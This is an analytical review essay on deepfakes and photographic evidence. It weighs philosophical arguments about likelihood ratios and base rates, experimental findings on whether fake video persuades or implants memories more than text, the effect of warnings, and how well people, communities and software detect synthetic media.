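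In *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, Sorell (2022) argues against Fallis that deepfakes do not make all videos less trustworthy. An educational film might use a deepfaked Franklin Roosevelt to show things Roosevelt really did, and it would not harm knowledge however many copies were made. Deepfakes that stay on servers in Antarctica hardly matter to a viewer in London, and neither do deepfakes of a minor Moldovan television actor she has never heard of. This is a good objection to the claim that every deepfake damages every video, but it leaves the argument from likelihood ratios intact, because none of these fakes makes the Londoner more likely to see a convincing picture of an innocent mayor taking a bribe.

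Fakes can also do harm when nobody believes anything false. Matthews and Kidd, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, imagine a radiologist who correctly judges a scan to be healthy, unaware that a hacker has added fake tumours to all the others in the batch. She is right only because she happened to pick up the one genuine scan, so it seems odd to say she knows the patient is healthy. Researchers in Israel had already made scans with fake tumours in 2019 and tested them on three radiologists.

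### Several pictures of one event

Several weak pictures can together establish a fact if they are independent. If two strangers photograph the mayor from opposite sides of the street, and each picture has a ratio of 10, the ratios multiply to 100, so the second picture raises belief from 53% to 92%. A third such picture raises it to 99%. Independence here means that one fake makes a second no more likely if the mayor is innocent, and one genuine picture makes another no more likely if she is guilty.

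Fakes from the same maker are not independent, because someone who has faked the bribe from the left can fake it from the right a minute later. Suppose he would do so nine times out of ten. If the mayor is innocent, the chance of seeing two pictures is then 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, rather than the 0.0025 that independence would give. If the mayor is guilty, the chance of two genuine pictures is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The ratio for the pair is 0.25 / 0.045, or about 5.6, lower than the ratio of 10 for one picture, so belief in the mayor's guilt drops from 53% to 38%. The second picture counts slightly in his favour because a forger is more likely to supply one than a second bystander is.

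In a crowd, a second bystander would almost certainly be filming, so the extra picture would leave the ratio roughly unchanged. For the same reason, a lone picture of something that hundreds of people should have filmed is suspicious.

Harris, in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, accepts that AI could mass-produce consistent videos of a false event, so that their agreement would be little evidence that the event happened. This removes the assumption that made the two Lewandowski videos so persuasive. But Sorell suggests that releasing many deepfakes of one candidate at about the same time would probably make each of them less believable.

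When viewers weigh several pictures as evidence, they need to know whether different people made them. One person may have made all ten clips posted by accounts opened last week, but clips shot by the crews of three rival broadcasters almost certainly come from more than one source.

### Whether viewers will adjust

In *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* (2026), the legal scholar Edward Cheng is much less worried than Fallis, because he expects people to adjust. In his model, people start with a rough idea of how often things of a certain kind are genuine, which he calls a base rate. This depends on how common forgery is, which depends in turn on how difficult it is. Shoppers accept banknotes with little thought because security features, criminal penalties and police work keep counterfeits rare. They are warier of what people tell them, since anyone can lie.

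Base rates of forgery have changed before. Cheng thinks people today have more reason to trust a handwritten note than a computer printout, because handwriting is harder to forge. When printing equipment was expensive, print was probably the more trustworthy of the two, and a printed letterhead was a good sign that a letter was genuine until colour printers became cheap. Similarly, he expects that if everyone can easily make passable forgeries of images, people will come to trust a picture only as far as they trust whoever presents it. He therefore argues that courts can manage with their existing rules.

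Cheng's base rates fit well with Fallis's ratios. In the middle row of the table, 45 of every 95 pictures of mayors taking bribes are fake, so the base rate of forgery is 47%. A viewer who knows this will be 53% sure of the mayor's guilt without calculating a ratio. But she has to use the base rate for pictures of this kind. If she uses the rate for all the pictures she sees in a day, most of which nobody had any reason to fake, she will trust the picture of the mayor far too much.

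The weak point is the assumption that base rates will adjust correctly and soon. A viewer who still assumes a ratio of 500 for pictures of bribes when it has dropped to 2 will be 98% sure of something that is only 18% likely. Another viewer may make the opposite mistake, having heard so much about deepfakes that he assumes a ratio of 2 when it is still 500, and be only 18% sure of something that is 98% likely. Cheng admits that jurors who don't know about deepfakes may misjudge recordings in the short term. He compares this with eyewitness identification, which psychologists have shown to be less reliable than most people think. The comparison doesn't help him much, because people have had a very long time to learn how far to trust eyewitnesses and still get it wrong.

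Even viewers who adjust perfectly for the risk of forgery lose information. A viewer who correctly puts the chance that the mayor took a bribe at 18% isn't fooled, but she still doesn't know whether the mayor took one. Before forgery became cheap, she could have learned that from the picture.

### Whether photographs stay reliable anyway

Atencia-Linares and Artiga's *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022) contains the most detailed reply to Fallis. They agree that deepfakes reduce the information in photographs and videos but deny that the loss is serious. Their argument relies on research into how animal signals stay honest, and they list four mechanisms.

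- **Common interest.** Nestlings beg when they are hungry, and both they and their parents benefit if the hungry ones get fed. Similarly, people who share family albums or list rooms on Airbnb mostly want pictures that show how things look.
- **Physical limits.** Funnel-web spiders fighting over a web make it vibrate, which shows how heavy they are, and a spider that its rival outweighs by 10% or more retreats. A light spider can't easily fake the vibrations of a heavy one. Polaroids are hard to alter for physical reasons too, and most cameras do so much automatically that the photographer has little chance to interfere.
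- **Cost.** A signal can stay honest if faking it costs more than sending it truthfully. Anyone can take a photograph with a phone, while a convincing composite takes extra work.
- **Punishment.** Rhesus monkeys harass a member of the group that finds food and fails to call. Newspapers and scientific journals punish people who manipulate pictures.

The difficulty of making deepfakes protects photographic evidence less than it did in 2022. That year, Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote that making a convincing deepfake was "far from easy", since it took a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, a lot of time and plenty of good footage of the person. Commercial services now supply nearly all of this. Atencia-Linares and Artiga also concede that viewers may stop relying on photographs if false ones become as easy to make as genuine ones and the remaining safeguards are too weak.

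Those mechanisms do look weak for a picture like the mayor's. Cameras still work automatically, but a viewer can't tell from a file on a screen whether a camera made it. Common interest is strong in a family album, but even an Airbnb host gains from making a room look bigger, and a sender who wants to ruin somebody has no common interest with the viewer. Punishment does little to deter someone with a throwaway account.

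They also argue that trusting pictures can make sense even when fakes are common. Bees may keep visiting flowers even if most are mimics without pollen, as long as a wasted visit does them little harm and missing a real flower does them a lot. Suppose a viewer gains 10 units from believing a genuine picture and loses 1 from believing a fake. She then does better by trusting pictures than by ignoring them until fakes outnumber genuine ones by ten to one. If most deepfakes are funny cat videos, she should keep trusting videos, because the few false beliefs she forms will do her little harm.

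Atencia-Linares and Artiga's argument is correct, but it shows only that trusting pictures can be worthwhile on average. They acknowledge that it does not cover the harm that a single deepfake can do to a reputation or a vote. If some fakes are harmful enough, even a few may stop people from trusting pictures. A false picture of a bribe can make an honest mayor lose an election, so voters can't treat it like a video where little is at stake.

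They are probably right about photographs as a whole, since most people have no reason to fake most things. Fallis's argument applies best to the much smaller number of pictures that someone would gain by faking. These include many of the pictures people most need as evidence, such as those of crimes, wars and political scandals.

### Judging a picture by its source

Viewers can also consider where a picture appears. Harris's *Video on demand* (2021) gives this as the main reason for thinking that fears of catastrophe are exaggerated. Viewers may all reject a very realistic video because its source is dubious, or all believe a poor one because they trust its source.

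A good source can restore much of a picture's value as evidence. In the worst row of the table, forgers produce a convincing fake for a quarter of all false rumours. If a newsroom checks every picture it receives and publishes 80% of the genuine ones and 2% of the fakes, its audience sees a picture in 40% of true cases and 0.5% of false ones. The ratio is 80, so someone who sees the picture there should be 90% sure that the rumour is true, compared with 18% if the picture came from an anonymous account.

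The newsroom's checks have produced this improvement, and many of them would also work for a written accusation. Reporters can find the witness, ask who else was there and trace any payments. Judging pictures by their source therefore protects people's knowledge of public events fairly well, but it does less to preserve the advantage pictures have over text as evidence.

Someone who believes only a few outlets will miss true things that appear elsewhere, as Harris acknowledges. Trusted channels can also fail. In July 2020 hackers took over more than 100 prominent Twitter accounts, including those of Barack Obama and Joe Biden, and used them to promote a bitcoin scam. A deepfake posted from one of those accounts would have had the owner's reputation behind it. Harris replies that getting a fake into a trusted channel is still much harder than making one, and that better security can make it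 even harder.

Disagreement about which sources to trust is a bigger problem. Suppose a second viewer thinks the same newsroom is corrupt and publishes half of the fakes it receives. For him the ratio is 3.2, and after the broadcast he is 26% sure of the mayor's guilt, while his neighbour, who accepts the 2% figure, is 90% sure. Both reason correctly from what they believe about the newsroom. When pictures had a ratio of 500 whoever published them, these two people would have agreed. Cheng regards such polarization as a worse threat to fact-finding than deepfakes, and says the rules of evidence can do very little about it. He treats the two as separate problems, but cheap forgery makes polarization worse by removing a kind of evidence that could persuade people who did not trust each other.

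## Whether false pictures move people more than false text

The viewers in the mayor example weighed a picture by estimating how likely it was to be fake. Real people may not be able to do this. If the sight of the mayor pocketing cash has the visceral effect that Dolezal and colleagues suspect, reasoning about forgery will not fully remove the impression, and false pictures will do more harm than their value as evidence would suggest.

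Researchers can compare deepfakes with written versions of the same stories by measuring belief, changes of opinion, false memories, and how much people keep relying on a story after learning it is fake. The literature is still small. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review, covers 22 papers. Several of the most cited experiments did not include a group that read a text version.

### Belief and persuasion

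Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, measured separately whether people believed an event took place and whether it persuaded them. They drew messages for 7,609 Americans from 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each message, they randomly assigned each person to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or receive nothing. One clip showed Senator Bernie Sanders arguing for free public college. People who had watched or read it rated how sure they were that Sanders had really said this, and everyone rated how much they agreed with his argument.

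Compared with text, video made people more likely to believe that the event had happened, by 0.26 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.28 for the COVID-19 clips. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average.) The effect on opinions was much smaller, at 0.08 and 0.11. A randomly chosen viewer would have about a 57% chance of being more convinced than a randomly chosen reader that the event happened, and a 52% or 53% chance of being more persuaded by the message. If video made no difference, both chances would be 50%.

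The largest effect any clip had on opinions was smaller than the smallest effect any clip had on belief. The statistical model pulls the estimates for individual clips towards the average, so the clips probably differ somewhat more than these estimates suggest. Age, party and political knowledge made no consistent difference to how persuasive video was.

The paper's title calls video's persuasive advantage over text "minimal", which is fair in absolute terms, but the transcripts had little effect either. Compared with receiving nothing, reading one moved opinions by 0.07 standard deviations in the first study and 0.14 in the second. Adding the extra effect of video gives about 0.15 and 0.25, so video was roughly twice as persuasive as its transcript. The effects of both are small because one short message rarely changes anyone's mind about politics.

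Wittenberg and colleagues think the gap in persuasiveness between video and text may be smaller in ordinary life, since a transcript is a dull way to present an argument and a good newspaper column might do better. But the gap may also be larger, because their participants had to look at whatever they were randomly assigned, while someone scrolling on a phone may stop for a video and skip three paragraphs of text.

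All 72 clips were genuine recordings, so the experiment gives a rough estimate of how much more effect a flawless deepfake could have than text with material of this kind. That makes it useful for judging deepfakes in late 2026, despite its date. But most of the material was unsurprising, such as Sanders's support for free college. Video might help more with a claim that people would otherwise doubt.

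For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger used a more surprising claim, an invented scandal involving Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. They made the deepfakes with a professional actor and industry partners. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real news in fall 2020. For some, the feed also contained the scandal as a video, an audio clip, a text story or an obvious comic impersonation. Others saw a campaign attack advertisement or nothing false.

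The deepfake video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the fake audio 44% and the fake text 42%. Feelings towards Warren worsened slightly more after the video than after the other fakes, but the difference was not statistically significant. The video also did not produce significantly more hostility than the attack advertisement.

A small advantage for video could go undetected in an experiment of this size, but probably not one as large as Wittenberg and colleagues found. If the six groups were about equal, each had about 950 people, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups was about four and a half percentage points. A gap of 0.26 standard deviations would have put the video group at about 52%. So the two experiments' results on belief do conflict, and the reason affects what to expect from newer deepfakes.

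One likely reason is that people noticed flaws in the fake. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, tested this with an educational video about viruses. They replaced the presenter's face, voice or both with synthetic versions and showed the videos to Americans in 2023. The 365 people whose answers they kept found the deepfakes less credible than the original, but learned about as much from them. The software animated a face only 256 pixels square, which is crude by current standards. If similar flaws made the Warren video less credible, a current generator would restore most of that credibility, and the fake should do about as well against text as a genuine recording does. The figures from genuine clips are therefore probably a better guide to belief in late 2026 than the tie at 42%.

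The text also differed between the experiments. A news story about a scandal is more natural to read than an annotated transcript, and more people may believe it. Christopher Lucas, one of the researchers, thinks party loyalty matters more. He says people tend to doubt a scandal that makes their own side look bad, whatever form the evidence takes.

### Mixed results from other countries

Groh and Sankaranarayanan (2024) point out that there is little direct evidence that people believe AI-manipulated video merely because it looks real. For ordinary false video, they cite an experiment in India, where false videos on WhatsApp had already led to mob killings, and in this experiment video had a clear advantage. Interviewers in and around Delhi and Patna showed 180 people one false news story each on a phone, as text, audio or video. The three stories were about rice made from plastic, a supposed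 terrorist posing as a clothes salesman, and a politician whose speech somebody had slowed down to make him sound drunk.

People rated the videos 4.58 for credibility on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.94 for audio and 3.87 for text. The gap between video and text was about 0.4 standard deviations. When the interviewers asked whether the story was real, 58% of the video group said yes, compared with 33% of the text group. With only about 60 people in each group, the true difference could easily be as small as 10 percentage points or as large as 40. People who cared little about the topic found the video more credible, while those who cared a lot found the text and audio more credible.

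In *You Won't Believe What They Just Said!*, Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber (2022) compared a political deepfake with written disinformation in an experiment with 1,244 people in the Netherlands. The deepfake was no more persuasive than the text.

The best recent evidence that false video does more damage than false text comes from an experiment with 2,085 people in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025). Fake videos suggesting a scandal substantially harmed an innocent politician's reputation, while fakes in text alone did not. The harm was evident in people's attitudes, emotions and voting intentions. The videos covered three kinds of scandal (sex, corruption and prejudice), so the result does not depend on one unusually effective script.

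Dan also found that it made no difference whether the forger used AI or conventional editing. This supports half of what Dolezal and colleagues suspect. False video can hurt someone more than false text, but deepfakes are no more powerful than older kinds of fake video. On this evidence, AI makes the problem worse mainly by letting many more people make such videos, about many more targets.

### Pictures that prove nothing

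Even a picture with no value as evidence can make a claim seem truer. In a 2012 study, Eryn Newman and colleagues showed people the names of celebrities and asked them to decide quickly whether a claim about each one was true. Some people judged the claim that the celebrity was alive, and others judged the claim that the celebrity was dead. Some names appeared beside a photograph of the celebrity at work, which can't show whether the person has died since. When the name was unfamiliar, people were more likely to call either claim true if they saw a photograph. Photographs had a similar effect on general knowledge claims, such as that giraffes are the only mammals that cannot jump.

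The usual explanation is *processing fluency*, or how easily people take something in. A photograph helps a reader picture what a sentence is about, and people tend to mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Wegmann and colleagues cite similar findings for text that is easy to read and audio that is easy to hear.

Newman and colleagues also replaced the photograph with a short verbal description of the celebrity. The description raised belief in much the same way, so the effect is not limited to photographs. Both pictures and descriptions make a claim easier to imagine.

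This kind of influence does not require a deepfake. A website that falsely accuses the mayor could add a genuine photograph of her at her desk, or an AI illustration of a brown envelope that nobody would mistake for a record of the event. Image generators make such pictures free, but stock photographs were already cheap. Adding a picture also seems to help only modestly when the claim is political. In 2020 Michael Hameleers and others showed false political posts to 1,404 Americans, who found those with pictures only slightly more credible than those with text alone.

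### False memories

A picture could also have a lasting effect by changing what people remember. When a scene comes to mind, people use clues such as how vivid and plausible it is to judge whether they saw it, dreamed it or heard about it. Psychologists call this *source monitoring*. A realistic video of a false event could leave people with a vivid scene that later feels like a memory.

The best-known demonstration is much older than deepfakes. Kimberley Wade and colleagues (2002) obtained childhood photographs of 20 adults from their relatives and edited one picture of each person to show a hot-air balloon ride that never took place. They then interviewed everyone three times over one to two weeks about the false event and several real ones. By the end, half of the participants remembered something about the ride.

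This result doesn't show whether photographs mislead people more than text, because everyone saw a doctored photograph. *Face/Off* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment that compared the two. Some people saw a doctored photograph of themselves in the balloon, and others read a misleading description of the ride. The photograph produced false memories in 50% of people and the text in 80%. This may be because readers have to imagine details such as the colour of the balloon and who was standing next to them, and later mistake these details for memories. A photograph supplies the details, so people who see one have less to imagine.

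Doctored video had a stronger effect in another experiment by Wade and colleagues, which Murphy and colleagues also describe. People took part in a gambling task beside another participant, whom the researchers later accused of cheating. Those who watched a doctored video of the cheating were three times as likely to sign a statement saying they had seen it as those who had only heard that such a video existed. But hearing that a video exists is different from reading a detailed account of what it shows, and someone may sign a statement without remembering any cheating.

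Murphy and colleagues then ran a comparison with deepfakes. They told 436 people, mostly young adults, that the study was about film remakes. Each person read short descriptions of six remakes, two of which did not exist, and also watched clips for half of the six. The clips for the non-existent films were deepfakes from YouTube or Reddit that put a new actor's face into the original film. The table shows how many people remembered each one.

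| Remake that does not exist | Text and deepfake clip | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
| *The Shining*, with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie | 40% | 39% |
| *Captain Marvel*, with Charlize Theron | 75% | 70% |
| *The Matrix*, with Will Smith | 39% | 45% |
| *Indiana Jones*, with Chris Pratt | 42% | 44% |

The average is about 49% in both columns. Each percentage comes from only about 110 people, so the differences for single films mean little. Across all four films, deepfakes are unlikely to have an advantage of more than about seven points.

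The measure is rather generous, however. Murphy and colleagues counted people as remembering a film if they said they had seen it, seen clips of it or merely heard of it. The count therefore includes people who only thought they had heard of a Will Smith *Matrix*, and it doesn't measure how vivid the memories were. Video might be expected to have more effect on vividness than on the number of people who misremember. The stakes are also low with film remakes, and people may check their memory more carefully when somebody's career depends on it.

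Experiments with political stories have had broadly similar results. Murphy and colleagues cite an earlier study that presented invented news stories as deepfakes, as text, or as text with a photograph. Many people who saw a deepfake developed a false memory, but deepfakes did not reliably produce more false memories than text with or without a photograph.

*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) repeated the comparison with homemade deepfakes of politicians, which are closer to what an amateur could produce. The 443 participants saw, heard or read about invented scandals. According to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, the targets included the Irish politicians Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. The deepfakes planted false memories and in some cases lowered people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%. They did not consistently do better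 than plain text, though in one comparison that PsyPost reports, false memories occurred in 6% of people after text and 14% after audio or video.

The main evidence on newer AI tools comes from Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), who tested 200 people in four groups of 50. Everyone first looked at a set of ordinary images and then did an unrelated task. One group then saw the same images again, while the other three saw versions that AI had edited, turned into video, or both. People who saw videos made from edited images later had 2.05 times as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again, and they were more confident in them. This is good evidence that AI-made pictures can distort the memory of something a person really saw. No group read a false description instead, so the experiment can't show whether text would have distorted memory as much.

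### Influence after a warning

If a picture's effect is visceral, it should persist even when people learn the picture is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a one-minute video in which an invented local official seemed to admit on a hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. Clark and Lewandowsky had used software to replace the actor's face with another man's. Before the video, some participants read a specific warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. A control group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words.

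Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning it was impossible to say, and explained their answers. The table gives the main results of the second experiment.

| What people saw | Average guilt rating | Thought him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Control video | −0.29 | 10.4% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47.1% |
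| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |

The deepfake raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control group's when people got no warning and 0.91 points above it when they got a specific warning, so a little over a third of the effect remained. These figures are rough because the groups had between 34 and 48 people.

The third experiment used newer technology, a generative AI program, to produce a video of a vegan influencer confessing that someone had seen her eating meat. The specific warning reduced the share of participants who believed this because of the video from 87.5% to 56%.

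Some people relied on the video even though they agreed that it was fake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who had read the warning said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. More than half of those 52 still used what Carter said in it to conclude that he was guilty. Many seem to have relied more on what they saw than on the warning when they judged the video to be fake. Asked to explain that judgment, 42% of the 52 mentioned the warning, while 62% mentioned something in the video itself, such as a visual defect.

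Some of the influence that the video kept despite the warning may be reasonable. In the first experiment, people who had read the warning were asked whether the video was fake, and their average answer was closest to "maybe yes". Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 70% chance that the video is fake. She would be 90% sure that Carter is guilty if it is genuine, and 20% sure if it is fake. She should then be 41% sure overall, about twice as sure as if she had never seen the video. She would count as ignoring the warning even though she mostly believed it.

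Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another problem. Carter and his crime were invented, so participants had to judge a fictional character's guilt from a video that was fake within the fiction. Some may have judged him as viewers judge a murderer in a film, whom they consider guilty even though they know an actor played him. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this confusion in the written explanations but could not rule it out.

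A larger study confirmed the basic result. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Everyone read a briefing about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a woman said she had seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, driving the car. Half of these viewers first read a warning that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was probably false. The warning clearly reduced how guilty they thought Whittaker was, but they still gave him higher guilt ratings than people who had read only the briefing.

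In the second experiment, a voice introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Among people who were warned and heard about the convictions, the deepfake still had about half the effect it had on people who were not warned and heard she was a doctor. Her reputation should not matter to anyone who is sure the video is fake, because then she never accused anybody. But the statistics Spearing and colleagues report imply that it mattered about half as much to people who had read the warning as to those who hadn't. This fits the idea that many viewers thought the video was probably fake but might show a real witness, and so still considered how credible she was.

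Neither team included people who read the same accusation in writing. The control group in the hit-and-run study never came across the accusation, so the experiment compares an accusation with no accusation. This is a serious gap because psychologists first used written stories to show that false information can keep influencing people after it is corrected, which they call the *continued influence effect*. One explanation is that a correction leaves a hole in the story. If Whittaker was not driving, nobody knows who was, and people prefer a doubtful culprit to none. That would apply equally to a false newspaper report.

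Other recent experiments suggest that fake videos can do harm even when viewers doubt them. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 people a false message about a politician as a deepfake, a crudely edited video or a miscaptioned one. People did not find the videos very credible, but came away with false beliefs anyway. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study of more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected that the clips were fake. Fact-checks did not fully repair the damage, but most of it faded within a week. Such a short-lived effect could matter if the clip appeared three days before an election, but it would do much less to a reputation over a year.

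Fact-checks worked better in Dan's experiment, where reading one greatly reduced the harm and sometimes eliminated it. It is hard to explain why these results differ without a study that tests the same correction for several politicians. Outside the laboratory, many viewers get no warning. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, found that platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in a sample of posts on sensitive topics.

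### How large the difference is

People are somewhat more likely to believe that an event happened when they see it on video than when they read about it. The best estimate of the difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would raise the share of people deceived from, say, 42% to 52%. Individual experiments have found differences ranging from zero to 25 percentage points. The effect on political opinions is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, although Dan's results show that it can be considerably larger when the video shows a scandal.

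In direct comparisons, false text usually produced about as many false memories as false pictures did, and in the balloon experiment it produced more. We don't yet know whether pictures are harder to disregard after a correction. Clark, Lewandowsky and Spearing's experiments show that deepfakes still influence people who have been warned about them, but the experiments had no text group, so they can't show whether false text would have less influence after a warning.

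These results are consistent with the argument that photographs have more value as evidence to lose than text does, because the experiments measure what people believe soon after seeing a picture, not how much it should count as evidence. If 42% of people will believe a scandal after reading a few lines of text, most of them didn't need a photograph to be convinced, though an editor or a jury settling a dispute might.

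An experiment on the missing comparison would now be fairly cheap. Researchers could show people the same accusation either as text or as a video from a current generator, tell half the readers and half the viewers that it was false, and question everyone again a week later. They would need about 800 people in each of the four groups to detect whether a correction reduces the video's effect by 0.2 standard deviations less than the text's.

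## How well people and software tell synthetic from authentic

A warning can limit a deepfake's harm only after someone has identified the fake. Viewers usually try to do this by eye, but they do little better than chance on realistic material. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports a web experiment in which 165 people viewed portraits 20 at a time and decided which were real photographs. The real ones came from a public collection of captioned web images. Pavão used their captions as prompts in the image generator Midjourney v7 to create synthetic portraits with similar clothes, poses and settings.

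People correctly identified 52% of the synthetic portraits and 56% of the photographs, for an average of 54%. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic result, so the test used hard cases, but a forger would also choose the best attempt. People took about seven seconds per picture, and those who looked longer did better. Accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 26% to 87%.

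A larger survey, *As Good as a Coin Toss*, published in Communications of the ACM, tested 1,276 people on images, video and sound in a simulated news feed. They were right 51% of the time overall, 49% for still images and 51% for silent video. They tended to judge items authentic whether or not they were, giving that answer for 65% of the authentic items and 61% of the synthetic ones.

Participants judged the same 30 videos with 56% accuracy when they had sound and 51% when they didn't. They did worse on pictures of human faces (47%) than on landscapes (55%). Those who said they knew a lot about synthetic media did no better than those who had never heard of it.

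Older deepfakes were easier to spot. In the 2023 experiment with an educational video, Wegmann and colleagues asked viewers whether someone had digitally altered it. Of those who saw the version with a synthetic face and voice, 54% said yes. Of those who saw the untouched recording, 14% said yes and 39% said they didn't know. More than half of this second group therefore did not say the video was unaltered, although the question itself may have made them suspicious.

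*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people recognize synthetic news footage. The researchers collected 1,830 real clips of events such as wars, floods and accidents, then used nine video generators to make 16,056 synthetic clips, each starting from the first frame of a real one. Twenty reviewers watched clips without sound or any information about their source. They correctly identified 60% of the generated clips but also mistook 23% of the real ones for generated. They recognized 76% of the clips from one open model but only 41% of those from one commercial service.

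### Why a test differs from a feed

In many of these tests about half the items are synthetic. The share in an ordinary feed may be much lower, which would make a viewer's suspicions much less reliable. Suppose someone as good as Liang and colleagues' reviewers watches 1,000 clips, half of them synthetic. She flags about 300 synthetic clips and about 115 real ones, so 73% of the clips she flags are synthetic. If only ten of the 1,000 were synthetic, she would flag six of those and about 225 real ones, and fewer than 3% of the clips she flagged would be synthetic.

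Overall accuracy is a poor guide in the second case, because a viewer who believed every clip would be right 99% of the time and catch no fakes. The rates at which people flag synthetic and authentic items are more useful. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is 2.6 for these reviewers.

Even these two rates may not hold outside experiments, when people see pictures in a social media feed. People in an experiment know to look for fakes, while someone scrolling on a phone is thinking about other things and may look at each picture for only a second or two. She would probably catch fewer fakes and also mistake fewer authentic pictures for fakes. A feed also shows captions, comments and the account name, which most experiments leave out. These can help a viewer who considers them, but a false caption can mislead her.

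### Training and pooled judgment

Short lessons can make people better at spotting fakes, at least for a while. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel gave 1,200 Americans either no training or one of five brief lessons. Everyone then judged 15 images, ten of which were synthetic. People without training spotted 61% of the fakes. Those who read tips about common errors, such as merged fingers or misplaced shadows, spotted 69%, and those who also saw an example of each error spotted 74%. The other three lessons (a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how generators work) made no statistically significant difference.

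Two weeks later, none of the trained groups did significantly better than the untrained group. The group that had seen examples spotted 68% of the fakes, compared with 64% for the untrained group. The lesson may also go out of date, since it teaches people to look for mistakes that newer generators make less often.

Geissler and colleagues say that their lessons maintained trust in real images, but the evidence for this is weak. People who had seen the examples accepted 80% of the real photographs, compared with 84% in the untrained group. The difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a loss of about nine percentage points. The researchers' planned test of whether any loss was too small to matter was inconclusive.

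If the averages are right, training made people say "fake" about a fifth more often for synthetic images and about a quarter more often for real ones. A trained person's judgment that an image was fake was therefore no more reliable than an untrained person's. Their judgment that an image was real was more reliable, because trained people missed fewer fakes. Among 1,000 images that included ten fakes, trained people would catch about one more fake than untrained people, but would also mistake roughly 40 more real images for fakes.

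People can also pool their judgments. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) examines r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community whose members argue about whether pictures and videos are real. Some members challenge the others with items whose origin they already know. After 12 hours, a program publishes an estimate of the community's opinion, and the poster can privately give the program the correct answer.

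Elmas had both an estimate and a confirmed answer for 285 such posts. Members were right about 72% of them, while calling everything real would have been right for 58%. The community missed 24 of the 119 AI-generated items and mistook 55 of the 166 real ones for AI-generated. Members probably choose odd-looking real pictures, which would make false alarms more common than with ordinary photographs. Only 37% of these challenges had a confirmed answer, so the sample may not be typical even of this community.

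The community also became more likely to mistake real items for AI-generated ones, with the odds of this error rising by about 16% a month over the year. It seems to have caught more AI-generated items too, so its overall accuracy did not change significantly. Its members seem to have become more willing to say "AI" rather than better at telling the difference. Newer generators may have contributed, because people who can no longer find obvious flaws may start to treat small oddities in real pictures as signs of AI.

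Pooling judgments works best when people make different mistakes. Individual comments that gave a reason were right 66% of the time, but on the 27 posts with at least four such comments, the majority was right 85% of the time. Pooling helps much less with images that fool nearly everyone. In Liang and colleagues' study, 633 generated clips fooled all five people who judged them. If those people's mistakes had been independent, only about 70 clips would have done so, and asking more people would not have helped much with the rest.

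Members of the community mostly argue about what they can see or hear. About 70% of the reasoned comments mentioned a detail such as a distorted hand or a strange movement, and only 4% involved tracing the item to its source. Yet tracing appeared in 21% of the program's summaries of the community's arguments, probably because one person who finds the original can settle the question for everybody. Members may be able to trace items more often than they did, since the rules forbid posting answers to challenges and looking them up may seem like cheating.

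### What detection software finds

Specialised detectors look for traces, often invisible to viewers, of the process that made a picture. A camera's lens and sensor leave characteristic noise in a photograph, while a generator can leave faint statistical patterns in its images. Engineers train a detector on many labelled examples of both, and it learns which patterns tend to come from which source.

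Vision-language models, AI systems that can answer questions about pictures, can also respond to implausible content. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) describes a synthetic picture of the pope with a rainbow flag. Three specialised detectors missed it, perhaps because the image was clean, but three vision-language models correctly called it AI-generated. The detectors caught another synthetic picture, of a figure meant to be Joe Biden in an ordinary-looking scene, but the vision-language models missed it.

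Software that treats unlikely scenes as suspicious may wrongly reject authentic photographs of strange events. Those photographs are the most valuable as evidence, because they show things people would not otherwise believe.

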